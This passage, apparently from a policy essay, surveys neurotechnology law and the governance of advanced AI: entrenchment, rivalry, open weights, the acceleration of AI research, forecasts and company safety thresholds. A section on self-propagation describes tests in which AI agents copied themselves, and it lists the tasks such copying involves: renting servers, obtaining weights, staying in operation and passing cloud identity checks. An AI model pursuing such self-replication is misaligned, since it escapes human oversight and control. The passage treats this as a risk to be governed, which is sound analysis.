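| Montana (2025) | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves, but not effects such as breathing rate | Get express consent |
| Connecticut (2026) | Brain and spinal cord only | Get consent first |

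A wristband that picks up nerve signals on their way to the hand might therefore fall under California's law but not Connecticut's. Meta has sold such a wristband with its smart glasses since 2025.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a global standard, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025), which asks them to implement its principles through legislation or other steps. It advises against using neurotechnology on children for non-medical purposes or to monitor workers' productivity, and it calls for explicit consent. It is not binding, but UNESCO expects governments to report on their progress.

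In report A/81/351, dated 27 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommends that states prohibit any compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the justice system, including lie detection and attempts to alter brain activity (Inside BCI, 2026). Consent would have to be explicit and revocable, and suspects would need access to an independent lawyer. He also warns that recordings from gaming or wellness headsets could end up as evidence in court, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). His recommendations are not binding and have no timetable.

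The OECD returned to the subject in October 2026 with a paper on neurodata that is also only advisory. It recommends clearer legal categories for brain data, clearer responsibilities for companies that handle it, common technical standards and more international cooperation. Its study of 16 firms in six countries may be more useful than the recommendations. The firms had dealt with medical-device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. The strongest existing controls therefore focus much more on whether an implant is safe and works than on what happens to its recordings. Britain's data protection regulator plans to consult on guidance in early 2027.

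### The European argument about infrastructure

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, thinks that even good rules on personal data would not address the larger problem. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement, it argues for governing the infrastructure: the devices, stored recordings, AI models, cloud services and business arrangements that together collect and use brain data. It is concerned that such systems might infer people's mental states, adapt to them and influence them in a continuous loop.

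Brain foundation models, general-purpose AI systems that developers train on large collections of brain recordings and then adapt to many tasks, could link hospital data, consumer headsets and workplace software. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers and hospitals have historically collected such recordings under tight rules. A company could train a model on old hospital recordings and its customers' headset data, then sell it to a maker of workplace software. The software's users would produce more data, which would improve the model and attract more buyers.

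Girardi's victory would do little against such a system. Emotiv could delete his recordings, but that would not undo their effect on a model already trained on them. By then hospitals and software firms might also depend on the model, and regulators would face their objections as well as the developer's.

This is a claim about entrenchment, the growing difficulty of changing a system whose parts have come to rely on each other. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, each new user adds to the leader's advantage. With neurotechnology, each new user would also supply material for the next version. The group's concern with infrastructure therefore makes the most sense before much of it exists. A government could act now, while few firms have a business to lose, by requiring devices to work with other companies' software or by funding a shared public collection of recordings.

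ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's five recommendations, which do not bind the Commission. The EU should protect brain data and the inferences drawn from it, ensure that brain foundation models are developed responsibly, and protect individuals when such inferences affect important decisions. It should also build its own public capacity to govern these systems and check whether existing EU law is adequate.

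China may be the first to test a public collection. Organisers of a conference in Shanghai planned to start setting up a national brain-data centre in early December 2026, so that hospitals and researchers could pool their recordings. A shared pool would weaken any single company's lead, but it could give the state easier access to people's brain recordings.

The European argument is still mostly a forecast. *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience* (2025), a review of the field, notes that researchers have mostly tested these models on selected data in controlled settings and have seldom checked whether they work at other sites. If the models work poorly outside the laboratory, there will be little infrastructure to entrench. The group concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and asks for rules in proportion to them. Requiring devices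 to work with other firms' software would fit that request better than strict limits on the models, because it would do little harm if the forecast proved wrong.

### Philosophers and neuroscientists together

Al-Rodhan wants philosophers to prepare for changes in the mind. Since the 1980s, philosophers in a field called neurophilosophy have used brain science to study old questions such as free will and the basis of moral judgement. Al-Rodhan proposes extending the field into "neuro-techno-philosophy", which would study what the mind will become once people can alter it substantially. If implants and drugs change how people feel and reason, old conclusions about human nature may no longer hold. Philosophers may also be enhanced, and might then notice connections that people now miss.

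His main practical demand is that philosophers and scientists each acquire some competence in the other's field. Philosophers would need to know the current science but would not have to run experiments. Scientists would need to learn how philosophers examine a question. He thinks science alone cannot settle what people should do with these technologies.

The question of whether Harrell's implant reads his mind shows why this might help. To answer it, someone has to know that the electrodes lie in an area that controls speech muscles and that the system relies on his attempts to speak. Someone also has to ask whether words a person thinks silently deserve more protection than words he is trying to say.

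In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University found that electrodes in the speech area could also pick up inner speech, with up to 74 per cent accuracy when participants silently rehearsed set sentences. The electrodes sometimes picked up numbers that participants were counting in their heads, though nobody had instructed them to say the numbers. As a safeguard, the team tested a password that the user must think before decoding starts.

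Al-Rodhan gives little evidence that such collaboration changes what people build, and the laboratory visits in nanotechnology produced only modest changes. The Morningside Group had a larger effect. In May 2017 about 25 neuroscientists, engineers, doctors and ethicists met at Columbia University's Morningside campus in New York. That November the group published an article in *Nature*, led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering, on privacy and consent, people's sense of control over their own actions, the enhancement of healthy people, and bias. The group proposed that companies should share people's brain data only if they had opted in.

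Yuste then worked with Girardi on Chile's amendment, and the Neurorights Foundation, which he co-founded, supported the laws in Colorado and California. Helped by an ally in the Chilean Senate, a collaboration between philosophers and scientists had contributed to binding law within about four years. The much better-funded centres for nanotechnology in society did not match this.

The privacy proposals were also the easiest to adopt, because few companies were making much money from brain data yet. The group's calls for limits on enhancement and strict regulation of military uses have had less success.

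The NIH BRAIN Initiative, the American government's brain-research programme, has brought technical and ethical discussion together inside a funding body. Its ethics group met in January 2026 to discuss brain foundation models, and the agenda, *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026), placed technical introductions before the talks on privacy, consent and bias. Margot Hanley gave the privacy talk, and her paper with Yeh and others appeared the following month. A funder can turn such discussions into grant conditions, though headset companies that rely on sales rather than grants could ignore them.

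### Whether enhancement is unstoppable

Enhancement means raising a person's abilities above a baseline instead of restoring lost ones. Al-Rodhan thinks it will eventually alter people so much that they are no longer recognisably human. He thinks nobody can prevent this, and that the only open questions are "when, how, and at what cost".

He starts from the claim that people repeat what their brains reward. He argues that five motives produce that reward most reliably: power, profit, pleasure, pride and permanency (roughly, the wish to last). Enhancement promises to serve all five, so he expects that people will almost certainly want to develop it and will not hesitate to use it. He concludes that refusing to develop or use it will fail in the long run, despite ethical worries.

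The motives are real, but a technology can appeal to them and still be abandoned or go unused. CFCs served profit and comfort well, and governments still phased them out. Human cloning should appeal to pride and the wish to live on, yet thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. The same motives can work against a technology. A ruler who values power has a good reason to stop rivals from enhancing themselves, and a healthy person who enjoys life may not want brain surgery for a slightly better memory.

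Al-Rodhan could answer that all this only delays widespread enhancement. If enhancement has a fixed chance of becoming common each year, however small, it will almost certainly become common eventually. But at 20 per cent a year there is an even chance of that within about three years, while at 1 per cent it takes about 69 years. The outcome is also only near-certain if the yearly chance stays fixed, and it may not, because costs, alternatives and laws can change even if the motives stay strong. If the chance starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, because rules tighten or interest fades, the probability that enhancement ever becomes common is only about 19 per cent.

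The form and extent of enhancement matter as much as when it arrives. The devices now in trials are for people with serious illnesses or injuries, although iXBT reports that Neuralink's users can already move a cursor faster than healthy people. A few hundred such patients would not transform society. Al-Rodhan cites the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's worry that enhanced people might claim more rights than others. This would become a serious problem if a powerful minority could buy much better memory or reasoning. Even if some enhancement is inevitable, governments could still influence who gets it and whether employers may demand it. Al-Rodhan's call for urgent foresight in public policy depends on governments having that influence.

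### Whether brain data need rules of their own

Muñoz supported Girardi's case but thinks the new laws should regulate data based on how they are used instead of where they come from. He argues that this would protect both basic researchers and the people whose data are recorded, without halting scientific progress.

A law that applies only to direct measurements of the nervous system could burden a university archive of anonymous sleep recordings, which threatens hardly anyone. It could also fail to cover an employer who uses a webcam, a smartwatch or the rhythm of a worker's typing to tell whether she is stressed. UNESCO tried to close this gap with the idea of "indirect neural data", which EBRAINS illustrates with eye tracking, heart-rate monitors and the analysis of facial expressions. But nearly everything people do reveals something about their minds, so a category that broad would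 soon fail to distinguish brain data from any other kind.

Some binding rules already depend on how the technology is used. The EU's AI Act prohibits emotion recognition at work and subliminal manipulation, as the Spanish government notes in its review of the field. The workplace ban has medical and safety exceptions, but it covers systems that analyse bodily signals in general, not only brain signals. Ordinary data protection laws, which most countries outside the United States have, probably also apply to much of what consumer headsets collect, according to Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata the new epicenter of data protection*.

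Rules about use can be enforced only when somebody discovers a violation, and an employer can buy mood scores from a data broker in secret. Limits on keeping recordings are easier to check, and they also protect people against uses that no legislator has thought of. It is probably best to prohibit harmful uses, whatever data they rely on, and also to make consumer companies delete raw brain recordings quickly unless the customer wants them kept. Approved research could be exempt.

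Legislators may also be taking exaggerated claims about mind-reading too seriously. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used a hospital scanner to recover the gist of stories that people were hearing or imagining. The system had to be trained on each person for about 16 hours in the scanner, it did not work on anyone else, and participants could defeat it by thinking about something different. Headsets are much less capable than the scanner. Laws that treat them as if they could read thoughts may frighten patients away from useful devices and give weak products free publicity.

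When police use neurotechnology, however, exaggerated claims about what it can do make strict rules more necessary. Since the 2000s some Indian police forces have used a brain-wave test that supposedly shows whether a suspect experienced the events of a crime. In 2008 a court in Pune relied partly on such a test when it convicted a student of murder. Suppose a test like this is right nine times out of ten, which is generous, and police give it to 20 people, one of whom is guilty. On average it will implicate about two innocent people for every guilty one. Guterres's proposed ban sensibly covers compulsory use of systems that "claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories", so it would apply without proof that they work.

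India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the police may not force such tests on anyone, and that the results cannot count as evidence on their own. Suspects may still volunteer, and Inside BCI reports that some do to clear their names. That puts pressure on other suspects, who may look as if they are hiding something if they refuse.

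## Advanced AI: what makes its development hard to steer

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Neurotechnology has so far shown few of the five conditions that make a technology hard to steer. Advanced AI shows four of them to some degree and the fifth, self-propagation, only weakly. It is not yet a clear case of a runaway technology, because no major government has seriously tried to stop its development and failed, but it comes close in one respect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops Claude, urged AI companies to slow down because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. Anthropic has since continued to build stronger models.

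### Entrenchment

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres. More than a billion people use AI. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate partway through 2026. Much of that revenue pays for more computing power, which makes the next models better and easier to sell.

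In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) argues that a technology has become infrastructure once other organisations arrange their work around it and can't replace it without serious disruption. Countries can become this dependent too. Herrera's examples are Spain and Chile, which may adopt AI widely without controlling the money, chips or models behind it. The argument is conceptual, and Herrera does not measure how many firms or states already depend on AI this heavily.

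This dependence mostly protects the AI that people already use, and does less to protect the development of stronger AI. If governments halted the training of new models, a billion users could keep the current ones, much as people kept their old refrigerators under the Montreal Protocol. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting better models would lose the most. There are far fewer of them than users, but they are rich and well organised.

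AI would be less entrenched than it looks if companies could easily stop using it, or if investors cut their spending on it with little resistance. Easy switching between suppliers would be weaker evidence of this, because a firm that can quickly replace one chatbot with another may still be unable to work without one.

### Rivalry

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did this to keep competitors from learning confidential details that might speed them up. Fear of rivals therefore limits what the public can learn about the technology, in addition to making companies feel they must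 move fast.

Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published figures on the company's training progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wrote that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own curve. Both companies made real concessions but gave up fairly little, because the curves show how well the models perform and not how to build them.

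Governments talk about each other in similar terms. The American government called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. China objects to those restrictions and has made self-reliance in chips and AI a national goal. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither statement commits anyone to slow down.

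Developers who would continue even if they were sure everyone else had stopped are not driven by rivalry in the sense used for nuclear weapons. Revenue that grows eightfold in a year is a good reason to continue regardless of rivals, so some of the talk about rivals may be an excuse. Offering developers a verifiable agreement to stop would help to show which of them would stop if their rivals did.

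### Diffusion

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public.

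A government that wanted to keep a dangerous new capability out of general use might have only about three months after a company first sold it. The government could have longer counting from the day a company first built it, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

Downloading a model also doesn't give anyone the means to train its successor, which still takes an enormous number of chips. The ability to use AI has therefore spread much further than the ability to advance it. The condition would weaken if the lag grew to several years, or if the handful of companies that publish strong models stopped doing so, though stopping would affect only future models.

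### Self-propagation

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer, could copy themselves. They gave two downloadable models the tools to operate their own machine and told them to replicate. One succeeded in five out of ten trials and the other in nine. Copying files on a machine the model already controls is easy, so these results are less alarming than they sound.

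The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests (2025) divided the problem of AI models copying themselves without human help into 20 groups of tasks, such as renting servers, obtaining weights and staying in operation. The best model did well on 15 of the groups when given ten attempts at each task. But models struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Newer models would almost certainly do better.

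A gene drive spreads through mosquitoes' own reproduction, but each copy of an AI system needs hardware to run on. A server with eight high-end chips rents for about $20 an hour, or about $15,000 a month, and a copy would have to earn or steal that much to keep running. The system would spread only if the average copy set up more than one successor before someone shut it down. If cloud companies reliably caught such copies within days, self-propagation would hardly matter. A copy that supported itself for months would be a serious warning. Copies would be much easier to hide if capable models could run on ordinary computers.

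### A model of self-acceleration

In 1965 Irving Good argued that machines could design ever better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He did not account for how much harder each improvement is than the one before.

The time a doubling of capability takes is the research it requires divided by the speed of the research. Suppose each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling requires 1.2 times as much of it. The next doubling then takes 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, of the time. If the first takes 12 months, the total for all of them is

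12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months

If each doubling makes research only 1.25 times as fast, but the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research, then each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last.

| Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling takes | First ten take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 months | 54 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 62 months | 26 years |

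No real quantity can double infinitely many times in 60 months, so in the first case some limit must break the pattern before then. In the last case, AI also speeds up AI research, but progress still slows down. So evidence that AI helps its developers is not enough to show that an explosion is coming.

### How fast AI is improving

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's original paper, in March 2025, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on largely software tasks, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours.

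The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon might be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

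Equal multiples of task length also don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed that easy range some time ago, so it can't explain why the doublings have become faster.

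A bigger doubt is whether the tests resemble research. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model intensively wherever a computer can check the answer, but a computer can't check whether a research question is a good one. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report from their own work. He finds that estimates of the length of task AI completes 80 per cent of the time were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

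The figures Pachocki published are for an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity now falls by about 14 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent before.

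That does not mean that AI capability is growing seven times as fast. Broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend, and METR has suggested that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. The steep part of the trend also covers less than a year.

### Whether AI is causing it

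Progress can speed up because companies buy more chips, find a better training method or use research that had piled up. The perplexity data may be an example. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Human work and a backlog of computing power could have produced the whole break in the data.

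METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct evidence for a feedback loop. METR estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it. On those figures, without AI, Anthropic's models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Readers can't check the guess because most of the evidence for it is redacted.

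If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be adding far more than a doubling of labour. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest ideas are found first.

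Staff at Anthropic informally estimate that they work about twelve times faster. This is consistent with the calculation, but the calculation is flexible enough that many other estimates would be too. Anthropic also reports that its engineers each produce eight times as much new code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, gives a simpler explanation, that Anthropic's speedup may be the same change OpenAI went through earlier. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering, and nobody attributed that to AI doing research. Anthropic's doubling came a year or more later. Epoch AI, a research group whose index combines many benchmarks, also finds that the best models began improving almost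 twice as fast in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. When METR included every developer's models, its estimate for the recent acceleration dropped from 1.9 to 1.4.

In response to a related doubt, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone might show a single jump, but that Anthropic's internal models show a steeper trend. This rules out a one-off jump, but not the one-off change of slope that nostalgebraist describes.

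More data should settle much of this. In the first case in the table above, the pace keeps rising. A further speed-up at Anthropic in 2027, with no new training method and no faster growth in compute, would be strong evidence of a self-reinforcing loop. If the pace merely held steady, AI might only be making up for ideas getting harder to find. A return to the old pace while AI did a growing share of the research would count heavily against the loop.

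### What could break the loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks the Anthropic evidence makes the first step look much stronger but the second only slightly stronger, because computing power may run short there. He concludes that whether progress will keep accelerating "could still go either way".

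If a fifth of research time goes on waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, AI could never make research more than five times as fast, however quick and clever it became. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers could not discover them until someone built bigger data centres.

Large training runs take time too, typically three or four months by outside estimates. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first case in the model would reach that limit at the eighth doubling, after about four years. Capability would then double every three months, growing 16-fold a year. That would leave regulators very little time, though it wouldn't be an explosion in Good's sense.

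### Points of control

Few companies can train the most advanced models, so an agreement would need few signatures. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest patterns. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and can be photographed by satellites, so they are often harder to hide than nuclear bomb programmes have been.

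A limit on chips would slow rivals and the experiments needed for self-acceleration, but it would do little about models that people have already downloaded. The same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors could not tell from a photograph of a data centre what its owners are doing. The Acheson–Lilienthal board met the same problem with reactor fuel.

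If Raschka's estimate of three months is about right, the American restrictions have not kept Chinese developers far behind. Better algorithms weaken chip controls further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that more efficient use of computing power explains a very large part of the recent acceleration. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Inspectors could probably find 100,000 chips in one place, but 1,200 would be harder to find because they would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

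## Advanced AI: forecasts, thresholds and proposed limits

Limits on chips could take years to negotiate, so their designers have to guess what AI will be able to do when the limits take effect. Most forecasters have underestimated its progress. AI companies and the European Union have tried to rely less on predicted dates by setting in advance how capable or large a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Others want to halt or cap AI development.

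### How far off the forecasts were

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on other questions. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to what AI later achieved.

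| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that exaggerates their mistake. A better language model tends to do better on all four tests, so the forecasters made something closer to one large error about the pace of progress than four separate ones.

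Both groups, however, were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The experts expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated, by a factor of 60, how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

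Surveys of AI researchers have also erred in both directions. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The researchers typically expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, around 2050, but a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat the top human score on a recent Putnam paper in 2025. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and none could. Grace's team later asked when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, and the answer moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one, which suggests that such forecasts are not much use for setting the date of a law.

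More recent forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted the length of software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

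In November 2025 the same panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). These famous mathematical problems each carry a million-dollar prize. The forecast is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 per cent a year over fifteen years. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

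On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, reports Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, and in July it had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many of the site's users seldom update their answers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Still, the proof was a huge surprise even to people who had watched OpenAI release 722 manuscripts on open problems six weeks before, writes the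 mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

Most of these surprises come from mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up mainly in mathematics and programming, and warns that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check. So forecasts of AI's effects on hospitals or elections could easily be too high.

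Participants in a survey of predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but expected too little revenue growth and too much public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. These two errors may matter more for governance than the accuracy on benchmarks, because they mean that the industry gained more means to resist regulation, and voters put less pressure on governments to regulate it, than participants expected.

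### What a good record does not settle

The 2022 forecasting tournament was partly designed to find out who is right about the dangers of AI by checking the accuracy of participants' other forecasts. This didn't work, because accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about such long-term risks. The typical AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's views much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

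Readers can also misread a published forecast if they don't know what forecasters were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), points out that the experts were actually asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Forecasters should therefore answer 25 per cent whether they are certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" or see a one-in-four chance that everybody will.

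Medians also hide disagreement. In the 2026 survey, the median expert thought that AI able to outperform most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work would probably arrive before 2100, and if so, around 2050. But the experts' middle range was 2039 to 2065. A government that plans for 2050 would be badly unprepared if such AI arrived in 2039, but would lose little by preparing early if it arrived in 2065.

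### What European experts wanted and expected

Foresight can also mean asking which policies would last. In mid-2024 the research group Demos Helsinki questioned 29 European specialists in a two-round Policy Delphi, a series of questionnaires meant to bring out disagreements about policy (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025, *Governing rapid technological change*). An ordinary Delphi shows participants each other's answers and tries to bring their views closer together.

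Four-fifths of the panel thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Most (86 per cent) considered strong global institutions for governing AI desirable, but only about a quarter expected them by 2030. Ojanen and colleagues describe this as a gap between desirability and probability, with the most wanted policies among the least likely. One exception was severe government restrictions on large models within a few years, which the panel thought even less likely but only about half wanted.

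Their other main finding was that, for laws meant to outlast the technology they were written for, the panel cared more about whether authorities would have the staff and money for enforcement than about the methods the European Union has relied on. Those methods are technology-neutral wording, which avoids naming particular techniques, and regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision before they have to comply fully. Two-thirds of the panel called staff and money for enforcement very important, and sandboxes came last of six options. Several participants criticised the European Commission for enforcing the EU's data protection law weakly and hardly amending it.

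Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second. Ojanen and colleagues reply that this matters little for the finding on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty. That is fair up to a point, but the same defence doesn't work for another finding, that 80 per cent of the panel opposed relying on industry to regulate itself. The second round also had five respondents from the European Commission and Parliament, who may naturally think that European authorities need more resources. The two-thirds majority on that question was only 12 of 18 people. The study is better read as a list of considered opinions than as a measurement of what experts think.

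### Tripwires inside companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for over two decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerous capability. The sign was measurable, and everyone could see when it appeared, but nobody had agreed how to respond, so it was a warning sign rather than a tripwire. It was also some way from actual harm, since a system that can prove theorems may not be able to build a weapon.

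AI companies have tried to tie their safeguards to more direct signs of danger. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it as they improve. If the company finds the capability or can't rule it out, it must put stronger safeguards in place before releasing the model. These typically include filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic based its safety levels on the containment levels of biology laboratories, which grew out of those the biologists at Asilomar agreed on.

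The great advantage of this design is that no one has to predict when the capability will arrive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. OpenAI made a similar decision about an agent two months later. Both companies still released their products, so the thresholds led to extra precautions but little delay.

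At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. A company that keeps this promise could fall behind its competitors, and some companies have since weakened their safety frameworks. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude certain insiders with access to the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that no longer promised to stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

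Some of these revisions may have been sensible, because the early versions set requirements for models that nobody had seen. But a company that sets its own threshold can raise it when its models get close, and competition gives the company a reason to do so.

European law now takes away some of that freedom. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must write a safety framework, define levels of risk and estimate when their models will reach the next level. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must also assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks, and for checking that the whole system works. This guide to one of the code's commitments appeared fifteen months after the code itself, which dates from July 2025, so companies may have been unsure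 in the meantime what that commitment required.

### A threshold made of arithmetic

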